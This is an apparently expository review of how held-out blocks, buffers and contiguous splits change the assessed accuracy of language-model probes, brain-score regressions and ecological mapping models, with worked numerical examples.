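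Chu and colleagues withheld smaller regions, and did so at a later stage of training. They divided each city into a grid, with cells of about 555 by 527 metres in Los Angeles and 1.1 by 1.3 km in London, and sorted their Airbnb descriptions by cell. They then withheld a random 20 per cent of the cells. This left 179,801 descriptions for training and 46,449 for testing in Los Angeles, and 177,511 for training and 42,672 for testing in London.

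They then fine-tuned three language models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, to describe a location. The models received the location in several forms, including the number of its grid cell, its coordinates written as text, and a continuous encoding, which is a vector designed to be similar for nearby points. As a baseline, they copied the descriptions from the four nearest training locations.

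The scores below are for gpt-oss-20b. They measure how close the generated descriptions are in meaning to the real ones, and higher is better.

| Method | Los Angeles, observed | Los Angeles, withheld | London, observed | London, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid cell number | 0.513 | 0.492 | 0.545 | 0.508 |
| Coordinates as text | 0.558 | 0.533 | 0.566 | 0.552 |
| Continuous encoding | 0.556 | 0.552 | 0.573 | 0.561 |
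| Copying the nearest four | – | 0.521 | – | 0.531 |
| Random training description | 0.441 | – | 0.466 | – |

Across the three models, text coordinates did best overall at locations seen in training, but the continuous encoding did better than text in the withheld cells. Testing only on seen locations would have favoured the method that generalised less well. The grid number did worse than simple copying in the withheld cells. It is like a membership feature, because an unseen number gives the model no information about which other cells are nearby.

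The comparison with copying is the most useful part of the design, because it measures how much the neighbours supply. In Los Angeles, copying improved on a random description by 0.080, and the continuous encoding added another 0.031. Neighbours alone therefore achieved roughly 70 per cent of the total gain, and the proportion in London is similar. (This is approximate, as Chu and colleagues scored the random descriptions at observed locations.)

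The gaps in the data were also narrow. Because cells were withheld at random, a withheld cell away from the edge of the city almost always had a training cell next to it, and a phrase such as "near the beach" can apply to several cells. Chu and colleagues checked for this by sorting the test locations by distance from the nearest training location. Copying got markedly worse beyond about 200 metres, while the fine-tuned models declined more gradually. In the most distant fifth of locations, the continuous encoding was best in five of the six combinations of model and city, and combining it with text coordinates was best in the sixth. This is good evidence that the models generalise over hundreds of metres, but it doesn't show much about how they would handle a missing borough.

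The withheld cells were also not new to the language models, whose pretraining data presumably covered both cities. Before fine-tuning, two of the three models scored below a random training description. Chu and colleagues argue from this that the models had little information about the queried locations, but the low scores may partly reflect wording, because a random training description already has the style of an Airbnb extract and an untuned model has not learned that style.

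Chu and colleagues went back to random splits when they fitted probes to predict coordinates from these models' activations. They used five random splits of the training descriptions, so each test description could have neighbours from the same cell in the probe's training set. Fitting the probes on the observed cells and testing them on the withheld ones would have shown whether the activations, as well as the generated descriptions, generalise to places that fine-tuning left out.

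## Holding out decades and kinds of entity

When Gurnee and Tegmark removed a country from the training labels, the 70B probe's proximity error more than doubled, but it barely changed when they removed a period. They held out one century at a time for historical figures, one decade for entertainment and one year for headlines.

| Blocks | Model | Default split | Block held out |
|---|---|---|---|
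| Centuries (historical figures) | 7B | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| | 13B | 0.121 | 0.126 |
| | 70B | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Decades (entertainment) | 7B | 0.147 | 0.158 |
| | 13B | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| | 70B | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Years (headlines) | 7B | 0.258 | 0.264 |
| | 13B | 0.223 | 0.235 |
| | 70B | 0.182 | 0.200 |

With the largest model, the error rose by less than 4 per cent for centuries, 16 per cent for decades and 10 per cent for years. Most of the benefit of a bigger model also remained, which was not the case for US states. The 70B model's headline error was 29 per cent lower than the 7B model's under the default split, and 24 per cent lower with the year held out.

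A probe that loses little accuracy when a period is held out can still have a large error. The headline probe's held-out error of 0.200 is larger than the 0.164 for countries, although errors from different lists aren't strictly comparable. The table shows only that labels from the same period add little to what the probe learns from other periods.

### Removing a decade when the activations contain only decades

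Suppose the entertainment list had the same number of works from each of its seven decades, and the activations contained only a separate membership feature for each decade. A probe trained on all seven decades would predict the middle of the correct one (1955, 1965 and so on up to 2015). If one decade is missing from the training data, the probe predicts the training mean for every work in that decade, as with a missing country. The proximity errors below are calculated using a pool drawn equally from all decades, and each tie counts as half.

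| Decade removed | True centre | Prediction | Proximity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Centre of the right decade | 0.07 |
| 1980s | 1985 | 1985 | 0.07 |
| 1970s | 1975 | 1987 | 0.31 |
| 1960s | 1965 | 1988 | 0.50 |
| 2010s | 2015 | 1980 | 0.50 |

The probe dates 1980s works perfectly, but only because the 1980s are in the middle of the list. It dates 1970s works twelve years too late, even though it has labels for the 1960s and the 1980s. Training data on both sides helps only if something in the activations links the missing decade to its neighbours.

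The remaining three decades mirror those in the table, so the average over all seven is 0.38. The real list is not evenly spread, so its average would differ, but the published error for the 70B model is only 0.122, which separate decade features explain poorly.

Suppose six cumulative features replace them. The first is on for every work from 1960 onwards, the second for every work from 1970 onwards, and so on. If the researcher removes the 1980s, the features for "1980 onwards" and "1990 onwards" are always on or off together in the remaining data. The probe's prediction must rise by 20 years, from 1975 to 1995, when both turn on, and the ridge penalty splits that rise equally between them. A 1980s song has the "1980 onwards" feature on but not the "1990 onwards" one, so it gets half the rise and the probe predicts 1985. The same happens when any other interior decade is held out.

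If the researcher removes the 2010s from the training data, the "2010 onwards" feature is off throughout training and gets no weight. The probe then dates 2010s works to 2005, ten years too early, and their proximity error is 0.14. Averaged over the seven decades, the error rises from 0.07 to 0.09, close to the 0.017 increase that Gurnee and Tegmark found for the 70B model.

Every feature in this second network is still a yes-or-no label, but the activations now put the decades in order, and the probe's labels supply only the scale. The temporal hold-outs are therefore better evidence for a timeline than the spatial hold-outs are for a map. The timeline could be coarse, since nothing in the example puts works from the same decade in order.

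Features for broad eras, with no order among them, could also produce a small loss. Removing the headlines of 2014 leaves six other years of Barack Obama's presidency in the training set, so a probe using a feature for news about his administration would still date 2014 headlines roughly correctly. Removing a whole presidency would prevent this, but Gurnee and Tegmark used only one block size for each list.

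### Why places lose more than dates

In a timeline of 25 blocks only 2 are at an end, while in a five-by-five grid 16 of the 25 are on the border. Part of the advantage of having one dimension is therefore that more of the held-out blocks have training data on every side. Gurnee and Tegmark give only averages over blocks, so the published data cannot separate this from other effects of dimension, or even show that end periods did worse. If the whole entertainment loss came from the first and last decades, the error would have risen by 0.06 in each of them and not at all in the other five. Holding out bands of latitude, such as everything between 40 and 50 degrees north, would be one way to isolate the effect of dimension, because an interior band, like an interior decade, has training data on just two sides.

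The width of the blocks alone can't explain the difference in losses between dates and places. Among the lists of dates, losses were larger when each block covered more of the list's range. A decade is a seventh of the entertainment list's range, a year is an eleventh of the headlines' and a century is a thirtieth of the historical figures'. But countries had the largest loss of all, although the average country contains well under 1 per cent of the world places.

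A more important difference may be that countries have sharper boundaries in text than centuries do. Writers often name the country a town is in, and many borders separate two languages. Few texts about a composer treat 1 January 1800 as a boundary, so a language model may be less likely to learn a separate feature for each century than for each country.

### Evidence that activations order time

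*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) provides some evidence on this that doesn't depend on hold-outs. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues assumed that how often two years appear together in text, relative to how common each is, depends only on the interval between them, and checked that this roughly holds in real text. They proved that vectors for year words such as "1850", when learned from such counts, lie on a smooth curve. Each principal component of the curve is a wave over time, and faster waves let a linear probe tell apart years that are closer together. They found the predicted shape both in vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

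A smooth curve helps a probe interpolate across a missing interior period, but it helps less when the missing period is at either end. If a wave rises once from trough to crest over the whole range, the middle tenth of the range accounts for 16 per cent of the rise and the last tenth for only 2 per cent, so a probe relying on this wave would hardly separate the last period from the one before. The results concern the names of years, and the names of people and songs may behave differently.

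*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct check for the years 1990 to 2024. It averages the activations for each year, subtracts each average from the next, and tests whether the resulting steps point the same way. If the averages lie in order along a straight line, any two steps have a cosine of 1. If each year instead has its own feature, perpendicular to the others and equally strong, consecutive steps have a cosine of −0.5, because each step adds the feature that the next one removes. This test is harder to pass by accident than a linear fit to the 35 averages, since a probe with thousands of weights could fit 35 points perfectly in either case.

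Features for single years may exist as well. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) reports features that respond selectively to particular years between 2015 and 2024. The features come from transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate part of a language model with many features, few of them active at once. The pattern over time was fairly smooth in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, and jagged in LLaMA 3.2 1B. But the method rescales every feature so that its lowest yearly value is 0 and its highest is 1, which would make even a feature that barely distinguishes the years look selective.

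Gurnee and Tegmark also intervened on the release-date neuron in the 7B model. They gave the model a prompt saying that a famous work "was written in 19", fixed the neuron's activation at a range of values, and recorded the predicted decade. Changing this one neuron could change the prediction for a song, a film and a book. The demonstration covers only three works, but the model's output, unlike a probe's, does not depend on labels that a researcher supplied.

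### Forward-only tests

In all these hold-outs except the one for the last period, the training data include dates later than the test dates. Forecasters usually train on earlier observations and test on later ones, because they will use their models to predict the future. A forward-only test for entertainment works could train the probe on works up to 1999 and test it on later ones.

Every correct answer then lies outside the range of the training labels. The probe would date all the later works to 1975 if the network had separate decade features, to 1995 if it had cumulative features, and correctly if it had a single straight time direction. A forward-only test distinguishes these three networks more clearly than removing one interior decade does. A failure would be ambiguous, though, as it is at the edge of a map.

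A researcher can repeat the test with a rolling origin, training on the first two decades and testing on the third, then adding the third to the training data and testing on the fourth. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, warns that this still makes less than optimal use of the data. For a 70B probe the shortage would be severe. If the works were evenly spread, two decades would supply about 7,200 training names for 8,192 weights. Karkada and colleagues found that a probe's test error peaks when the number of dimensions it uses equals the number of training words, so a poor early score could come from the size of the training set. (The ridge penalty should soften this peak.)

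Research on time series is mixed on whether data splits need to respect time order. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation*, show that random cross-validation can be valid for models that predict a series only from its own past values, provided that the errors are uncorrelated. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, tested eleven ways of estimating forecast error on 62 real series. They applied each method to the first 70 per cent of each series and compared its estimate with the error on the rest.

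The answer depended on whether a series was stationary, meaning that its mean, its variance and the dependence between values a given interval apart stay constant over time. Random cross-validation ranked best on the 31 stationary series but among the worst on the 31 non-stationary series, where forward-only tests did best. Overall, cross-validation tended to underestimate the error and forward-only tests to overestimate it. Mozetič, Torgo and colleagues (2018), in *How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?*, found the same two biases on 138 datasets of tweets. Random cross-validation was significantly worse on these datasets than cross-validation with contiguous blocks, but the best cross-validation and forward-only methods did not differ significantly.

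A date target is never stationary, because its mean rises with time. According to *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009), the only reasonable approach for non-stationary series in general is to train on the first part and test on the rest. That advice is for predicting the future, but training on works from 1970 onwards and testing on those from the 1950s and 1960s would be just as informative about a timeline.

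### Gaps between training and test periods

Headlines about a story that broke in late December 2014 were still appearing in January 2015. If a researcher holds out 2015 and trains on everything else, near-duplicates end up in both the training and test sets. The remedy is a buffer period between the two that the researcher uses for neither.

*Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* (2023) describes two standard versions of cross-validation with a buffer. In h-block cross-validation, the test set is a single observation, and the h observations on each side of it are dropped from the training set. In hv-block cross-validation, the test set is a block of 2v + 1 observations with a similar buffer around it. A forward-only test needs a buffer on only one side.

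Gurnee and Tegmark describe no buffers. Dropping three months on each side of 2015 would remove most of the running stories, but it would widen the gap in the labels from 12 months to 18, so the probe would have to interpolate further. Buffers also don't reliably improve the estimate. On one of Cerqueira and colleagues' three artificial processes, a rolling forward test with a gap ranked best, but on another, the rolling tests ranked worst with or without a gap.

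### Removing one kind of entity

A good latitude probe could also be the sum of two unrelated directions, one for the latitude of cities and one for the latitude of lakes. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe without any entities of one kind, then scored it on that kind. They did not remove kinds that make up most of a list, so populated places stayed in the world training set and songs in the entertainment one. Each entry below gives the average proximity error under the default split and then with the kind removed.

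| Dataset | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.120 → 0.151 | 0.117 → 0.147 | 0.113 → 0.147 |
| US places | 0.206 → 0.262 | 0.197 → 0.259 | 0.173 → 0.203 |
| New York City places | 0.313 → 0.367 | 0.310 → 0.377 | 0.266 → 0.322 |
| Historical figures | 0.164 → 0.168 | 0.153 → 0.159 | 0.149 → 0.149 |
| Entertainment | 0.224 → 0.305 | 0.207 → 0.283 | 0.159 → 0.271 |
| Headlines | 0.199 → 0.289 | 0.171 → 0.266 | 0.144 → 0.219 |

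Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that the probes largely generalise across kinds of entity, with entertainment as the main exception. This fits the 70B model, where error on entertainment rose by 70 per cent, although error on headlines also rose by half. In the two smaller models, performance fell more on headlines than on entertainment.

The results for historical figures and world places are good evidence against entirely separate directions for each kind of entity, but they do not support a map or a timeline, because the training set still contains other entities from the same country or decade. If a probe trained on songs from outside the 1980s accurately dated books from the 1980s, that would rule out both separate directions and help from training examples in the same decade.

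### A constant offset in dates

Gurnee and Tegmark say in a footnote on entertainment that the Spearman correlation stayed high. They suggest that the probe's bias failed to generalise because the kinds of work are not evenly distributed in time. On this reading, the probe orders the books correctly but dates them all too early or all too late by about the same number of years.

The offset would have to be large. If the predictions are spread evenly over 70 years, a prediction that misses by e years has roughly 2e/70 of the others closer to the true date. Proximity errors of 0.159 and 0.271 then correspond to average misses of about 5.6 and 9.5 years. If the original errors follow a normal distribution, a constant offset of about nine years would produce that increase.

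A difference in average date between the books and the training works would probably not shift the predictions this far on its own. A least-squares probe with imperfect information makes predictions that are too close to the average training date, and with errors of this size they move about 12 per cent of the way towards it. If the books were on average 20 years older than the training works, the probe would date them only 2.4 years too late on average.

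A more likely source is a component that the activations for all books share. The probe multiplies this component by its weights, which adds the same number of years to every book's prediction. The fit can cancel that number when the training set includes books, but nothing constrains it otherwise.

A calibration plot would show whether the error is an offset. The researcher groups the held-out books by predicted year and plots each group's average true year against its average predicted year. A constant offset gives a line parallel to the diagonal. If the probe has squeezed the dates together, the line is steeper than the diagonal, and if its predictions carry no information, the line is flat. Spearman correlation can't distinguish the first two patterns.

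Correcting the offset also takes few labels. With individual errors of about seven years, 50 labelled books would be enough to estimate the offset to within about a year. If subtracting this estimate from the other books' predictions brought their proximity error back to its level under the default split, the offset would account for the whole increase in error.

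## Brain recordings: shuffled against contiguous test data

Neuroscientists use the same kind of ridge regression as Gurnee and Tegmark to predict brain recordings from a language model's activations. They record brain activity while people read or listen to a text, then run the same text through the model. They often call the regression's performance on test data a brain score, and some have taken a high score as evidence that the model and the brain process language in similar ways.

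The regression now predicts a brain signal instead of a date, but its inputs and targets are still correlated over time. Consecutive sentences of a passage share a topic, so their activations are similar. Brain activity a few seconds apart is also similar, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. A random split, which neuroscientists call shuffled, puts some sentences of a passage in the training set and others in the test set. A contiguous split is a block hold-out of whole passages or stories.

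### The 2021 rankings and their data

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings using shuffled splits. GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, did best. On one dataset it accounted for 100 per cent of the variance that could be explained given the noise in the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted the recordings better, which Schrimpf's team took as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language.

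Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain* (2024). Each dataset is named after a researcher who collected it.

| Dataset | Recording | Text | Samples | Kept together in a contiguous split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | fMRI, two experiments with 9 and 6 people | Short passages, read | 384 and 243 sentences | Passage |
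| Fedorenko | Electrodes, 5 people | Separate sentences, read word by word | 416 words | Sentence |
| Blank | fMRI, 5 people | Eight stories, heard | 1,317 scans | Story |

fMRI tracks slow changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Feghhi and colleagues fitted a separate regression for every voxel, electrode or brain region, and scored it by out-of-sample R² with the training mean as the baseline. GPT2-XL's activations have 1,600 entries, more than four for each sentence in the larger Pereira experiment, so the regression can easily fit quirks of the training sentences.

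In that experiment, each test set contained 48 of the 384 sentences. With a shuffled split of that size, about 99.8% of test sentences have at least one other sentence from their own passage in the training set.

### The best layers become the worst

Feghhi and colleagues scored each of GPT2-XL's 48 layers. On the Pereira dataset, the early and late layers did best and the middle layers did worst under shuffled splits, but the middle layers did best under contiguous splits. The correlation between the layers' scores under the two kinds of split was −0.929 in the larger experiment and −0.764 in the smaller one.

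Studies that used shuffled splits on these data reported either the best-scoring layer or the last one. A researcher who chose the layer with the best score on shuffled splits would have tended to pick one that predicts new passages relatively badly, and might then have based a theory on what that layer computes.

In the Fedorenko data, the two layer profiles were positively correlated (0.622), so they did not show this reversal. Feghhi and colleagues suggest that electrode recordings have less autocorrelation than fMRI.

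### A comparison model that contains no language

Feghhi and colleagues built the Orthogonal Autocorrelated Sequences Model (OASM) to find out how much closeness in time alone could predict. For the larger Pereira experiment, they constructed it as follows.

1. Give each of the 384 sentences its own feature, which is 1 for that sentence and 0 for all others.
2. Within each passage, smooth these features with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) filter, so that a sentence also has positive values on its neighbours' features. At the width that scored best, 2.2 sentences, the filter's weights at distances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 sentences are in the ratio 1 : 0.90 : 0.66 : 0.39.
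3. Leave the values between passages at 0, so that sentences from different passages have perpendicular vectors.

Suppose the second sentence of a passage is in the test set and the other three are in training. Those three have positive values on the same four features, and no other training sentence does. The regression can therefore fit these four weights to the brain's responses to those three sentences, and its prediction for the test sentence is a blend of those responses.

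If the whole passage is missing from training, the regression gives its four features no weight and predicts the training mean, as it does for a held-out country when the activations contain only country membership. OASM's R² under contiguous splits is therefore 0 by construction.

Under shuffled splits, OASM scored higher than GPT2-XL in both Pereira experiments. Since two models can reach similar scores by predicting different parts of the signal, Feghhi and colleagues also fitted a regression on both together and computed

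$$\text{share accounted for} = 1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{OASM}}}{R^2_{\text{GPT2-XL}}}.$$

If GPT2-XL scored 0.10 alone, OASM 0.12 and the two together 0.14, OASM would account for 1 − (0.14 − 0.12)/0.10, or 80 per cent, of GPT2-XL's score. The measured shares were 81.5 per cent in the larger experiment, 62.7 per cent in the smaller one and 56.8 per cent for the Fedorenko data.

On Blank, OASM's R² was 103.6 times that of GPT2-XL. The ratio is this large mostly because GPT2-XL's R² was small, since the model did no better than chance on Blank under contiguous splits. The Blank scans are also only 2 seconds apart, compared with about 8 for Pereira, so each test scan has closer neighbours in time.

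The overlap does not prove that GPT2-XL's score came from irrelevant brain activity. Sentences in a passage also resemble each other in meaning, so some of what OASM predicts is probably a response to language. Participants read each Pereira passage three times, and the dataset averages their responses, which weakens any activity that differed from one reading to the next. Shuffled splits are still a problem because a model can raise its score equally by predicting the response to the passage or anything else that persisted while the person read it.

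### Rankings of models

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to 45 models and three ways of turning the activations for several tokens into one vector (last token, mean or sum). The table gives the correlation between GPT2-XL's layer profiles under shuffled and contiguous splits.

| Dataset | Last token | Mean | Sum | Share of GPT2-XL's shuffled score that OASM accounts for |
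|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | −0.60 | −0.86 | −0.85 | Over 80% |
| Fedorenko | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.52 | Over 50% |
| Blank | 0.46 | −0.65 | −0.44 | Nearly 100% |

The reversal on Pereira therefore doesn't depend on how the researcher combines tokens, but the reversal on Blank does. The Blank profiles are also less informative, because GPT2-XL can predict so little of those recordings.

Schrimpf's team had found that models such as GPT-2, which process text from left to right, predicted brain activity better than models such as BERT, which process it in both directions. With contiguous splits and the best extraction method for each model, Hadidi and colleagues found no consistent advantage on any dataset.

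Both the split and the way of representing a sentence contributed to the original result. On Pereira with contiguous splits, 51.1 per cent of the pairwise comparisons still significantly favoured left-to-right models when the regression used only the last token, but fewer than 10 per cent did when it used the mean or sum over tokens. A left-to-right model can combine information from the whole sentence only at its last token, so using that token alone may suit these models better.

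The link with next-word prediction also weakened. Among models that take context into account, it was significant in 6 of 12 combinations of dataset and extraction method under shuffled splits, and in none under contiguous splits. With noisy recordings from five or ten people, a real but modest relationship could easily go undetected, so these datasets no longer support the claim but don't show that it is false.

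Schrimpf's team had also reported that models which did well on one dataset did well on the others. Under shuffled splits, Hadidi and colleagues found this agreement for every pair of datasets and every extraction method. Under contiguous splits, it was significant in only 1 of 9 cases once they excluded the two models that give each word a fixed vector. All three datasets had the same leak under shuffled splits, and a model that exploits it on one will probably exploit it on the others, so agreement between them is weaker evidence for a ranking than it would normally be.

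### What a contiguous split leaves in place

Contiguous splits lowered GPT2-XL's scores on Pereira but left them above zero. Feghhi and colleagues found an R² of 0.032 in the larger experiment and 0.037 in the smaller. A much simpler regression on a sentence's length, its position in the passage and fixed vectors for its words scored 0.025 and 0.040.

These simple features still work on held-out passages because every passage has a first sentence and a last one. If brain activity changes regularly from the start of a passage to its end, a regression can learn the pattern from other passages and apply it to a new one. Similarly, a feature for French-speaking places helps a probe locate places in Belgium even when Belgium is held out of training. Researchers therefore need a baseline, such as sentence position, to measure what blocks have in common.

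The Pereira hold-out could also have been broader. Each topic in the larger experiment has four passages, and Feghhi and colleagues put at most one of them in a test set, so the regression was always trained on the other three. The contiguous scores therefore measure prediction on new passages about topics already in the training data. Holding out all four passages together would also test prediction on new topics.

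Averaging can also make a score look better than it is. Feghhi and colleagues set each voxel's negative R² values to 0 before averaging. If half the voxels scored 0.02 and half scored −0.02, this would raise the average from 0 to 0.01, a large change compared with scores of 0.03. Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, questioned the practice when he reviewed a preprint of the follow-up. The 2026 paper applies this rule only to each participant's overall average.

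He also objected that the preprint had standardised its features using the mean and standard deviation of the whole dataset, which lets information about the test data into training. The published version computes both from the training set alone. (This leak is usually far smaller than the one from neighbouring sentences, because a mean and a standard deviation say little about any single test case.)

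### Longer recordings and gaps

Nastase agreed that shuffled splits had undermined core results of the 2021 paper, but he called its datasets unusual and small and asked for tests on longer, more natural stories. Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025) report such a test in their paper on *LITcoder*, a software library for regressions of this kind. They compared three splits on fMRI recordings of 18 people who heard a 56-minute story and 49 who heard *The Little Prince* in English.

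On both datasets, the scores were highest with shuffled folds and lower with contiguous ones. They fell further when Binhuraib and colleagues trimmed the block boundaries to leave a buffer between training and test data. Leakage therefore isn't limited to the 2021 datasets. However, the comparison doesn't rank layers or models under each split, so it shows only that the scores were inflated.

Trimming matters more for one long story than for separate passages, because there the first scan of a test block comes directly after the last scan of a training block. The blood-oxygen response also continues for several seconds after each word. On two datasets, Binhuraib and colleagues found that adding activations from earlier moments improved predictions until the regression covered about 9 to 12 seconds. So training and test scans near a boundary partly reflect the same words.

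In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) recommend test blocks of consecutive time points, separated from the training data by unused gaps longer than the autocorrelation range of both the signal and the noise. If scans 2 seconds apart had a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation shrank by the same factor with each further scan, it would fall below 0.05 after 14 scans. The gap would then be 28 seconds on each side of a block, and the two gaps together would take up less than 2 per cent of a 56-minute story. A researcher cannot apply this rule directly to latitude or dates, which have no autocorrelation range.

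A gap between the training and test data can also fail if the researcher filters the recording before splitting it. Maier and colleagues warn that high-pass filters, which remove slow drifts, spread information across time points, and they advise filtering the training and test data separately.

### Replies from researchers who had used shuffled splits

Hadidi and colleagues identified eight studies that used shuffled splits. Of these, only Kauf and colleagues (2024) clearly stated that they had done so, and they argued that shuffling lets the training set cover a wider range of meanings. This is an advantage when each topic appears in only one passage. But the Pereira dataset has three or four passages per topic, so a researcher can hold out one and still train on the others, as both reanalyses did.

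Two of the 2021 paper's authors have since published work that supports contiguous splits. Idan Blank, its second author, co-wrote both critiques. Martin Schrimpf, its first author, is one of two senior authors on the paper about noise ceilings. In that paper's checklist, the rule about blocks and gaps also covers regressions from language models to brain data. The checklist is general guidance, and it neither defends nor retracts the 2021 rankings.

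The same paper gives a separate reason to doubt the 100 per cent figure. Researchers divide brain scores by an estimate of the noise ceiling, the highest score any model could reach given the noise in the recordings. Maier and colleagues show that the extrapolation method Schrimpf's team introduced in 2021 tends to underestimate this ceiling, which makes the resulting scores too high. Leakage between randomly chosen time points would raise the estimated ceiling, so the net error is unclear.

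Shuffled splits are rare elsewhere in the field. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies on other recordings, and only one used them. Nastase points out that researchers have found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores in much larger samples, including fMRI recordings from 100 people. Hadidi and colleagues agree that the evidence from other datasets tends to support the link. The 2021 claim may therefore be right even though its original evidence was unsound.

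### How leakage changes a ranking

Shuffling can change which layer scores best, because it adds more to the scores of layers whose activations distinguish one passage from another. Suppose that 10 per cent of a voxel's variance depends on wording that a model could use for prediction in any passage, 30 per cent comes from a level that stays constant within each passage, and 60 per cent is noise. The wording and the noise vary independently from sentence to sentence.

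Layer A captures the full effect of wording but has no information about which passage a sentence comes from. Layer B captures half of that effect and has a separate direction for each passage. Under a contiguous split, A can reach an R² of 0.10 and B only 0.05.

Under a shuffled split, B can also estimate the level of the test sentence's passage from the passage's three other sentences, which are in the training set. The best estimate explains a further 0.30² / (0.30 + 0.65/3) = 0.17 of the variance, where 0.65 is the variance left after removing the level and B's wording component. This raises B's score to 0.22, while A's stays at 0.10. The ranking of GPT2-XL's layers would reverse in the same way if its first and last layers separated passages more sharply than its middle layers. A researcher could check this from the activations alone.

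The same could happen with maps. Gurnee and Tegmark compared Llama-2's layers on their default split, so a layer that separates countries more sharply could score highest even if it contained less information about where the countries are. Scoring every layer with whole countries held out would show whether the later layers still do best.

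## Species and forest maps: how blocks and buffers are built

Ecologists ran into the problem of test data lying close to training data years before anyone probed Llama-2 for coordinates. They can count animals or measure trees at only a limited number of sites, so they fit a model that predicts the count or the biomass from climate, terrain and satellite images, then apply it to the whole map. Most of these predictors vary smoothly in space, so two sites a few kilometres apart have almost the same rainfall and temperature. A flexible model can use the combination of values to identify a location. Under a random split, it can then predict the value at a test site from the training sites around it, even if rainfall has no effect on the species.

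### Simulations with a known true error

Block cross-validation usually gives a higher error estimate than random splits, but that alone doesn't show that the higher estimate is right. Roberts and colleagues noted that few studies had checked this, so they simulated landscapes for which they could compute the true error.

Each of their 100 landscapes was a grid of 50 by 50 cells. The abundance of an imaginary species depended in complicated ways on four autocorrelated environmental variables. They predicted this abundance with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. To measure the true error, they trained the model on one landscape and tested it on the other 99, which followed the same rules but had independent spatial patterns.

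Random splits gave error estimates that were much too low. The estimates were far more accurate when Roberts and colleagues held out whole blocks, or single cells with a buffer around them, and most accurate when they also dropped test cells whose environment had no counterpart in the training data. The model's errors were autocorrelated up to about 10 cells apart. A buffer of that width was enough for single cells, but blocks had to be substantially larger than 10 cells because a cell at the edge of a block is right next to the training data.

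Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches*, extended this simulation to many more block sizes and buffer widths. The true root-mean-square error averaged 0.715. The last column below gives the share of landscapes where the best setting's estimate fell within the middle 90 per cent of true errors.

| Test data | Estimate, all settings | Estimate, best setting | Within target range |
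|---|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 0.440 | 0.475 | 2% |
| Square blocks | 0.664 | 0.738 | 61% |
| Clusters of nearby cells | 0.743 | 0.694 | 60% |
| Discs | 0.641 | 0.718 | 60% |
| Single cells with a buffer | 0.429 | 0.524 | 7% |

On average, random folds understated the error by 38 per cent. The best settings for blocks, clusters and discs all included a buffer.

Single cells with a buffer did well in the first paper's simulation and badly in the second's. The scoring may explain the difference. Mahoney and colleagues appear to have computed the root-mean-square error in each fold and then averaged over folds. In a fold with one cell, the root-mean-square error is the absolute error. If errors are normally distributed, their average absolute size is 80 per cent of their root-mean-square, so even a perfect method would have scored about 0.57 and missed the target. Pooling the squared errors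 before taking the root avoids the problem.

Blocking can also overestimate a model's error. Mahoney and colleagues got estimates that were too high when they used only two blocks or clusters, because the model then had just half the map to learn from. Roberts and colleagues simulated body mass in 50 related species, using evolutionary distance instead of distance on a map. Their estimates were also too high with five blocked folds, and with a buffer twice as wide as the distance at which autocorrelation in the errors ended.

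In their study of Douglas-fir habitats in western North America, the model's errors showed almost no autocorrelation beyond 220 km, yet its accuracy kept falling as they moved the test sites much further than that from the training sites. They suggest that competition, disease and tree genetics differ between distant regions. If so, the drop in accuracy with a wider buffer comes partly from these differences and not only from removing leakage.

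### Forest biomass in central Africa

*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) starts from two widely used maps of carbon in tropical forests, which had good validation scores but showed opposite patterns across central Africa. Random validation seemed a likely explanation for this contradiction.

To test this, they used inventories of 11.8 million trees from logging concessions in five countries. They averaged the plots into 1 km squares and kept 28,225 after filtering. A random forest then predicted the biomass of each square from 9 satellite variables and 27 environmental ones. Biomass was autocorrelated up to about 120 km, and the predictors up to 250 to 500 km.

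| Test | R² | Typical error, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Random split into 10 folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 clusters, each up to 150 km across | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Always predicting the training mean | – | 82 |

R² in this table is the squared correlation, which is unaffected by any shift or compression of the predictions. Out-of-sample R² computed from the errors is about the same for the random split, 1 − (56.5/82)² = 0.53, and slightly lower for the clusters, 1 − (77.5/82)² = 0.11.

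Ploton and colleagues also tested single squares, removing all training squares within a given distance of the test square. R² was 0.50 without a buffer, about 0.15 with a 50 km buffer, and close to 0 with buffers beyond 100 km. They skipped test squares whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data, so unfamiliar climates are unlikely to be the main reason for the drop in R².

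A second model, which had only the latitude and longitude of each square, did about as well as the full model at every buffer width. They also reversed the task and predicted latitude and longitude from the satellite and environmental variables. A model trained on 500 squares had an error of only about 25 km. This model is in effect a nonlinear regression probe. With labelled examples nearby, it can learn to convert combinations of rainfall and the light reflected by leaves into coordinates, even though these variables don't represent position. Similarly, a low error on randomly chosen test names is weak evidence that Llama-2 contains a map.

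Researchers often check a model's errors for autocorrelation, but that check would have missed all this. Ploton and colleagues found no autocorrelation in the errors after the random split, because the model's predictions already reproduced the spatial pattern.

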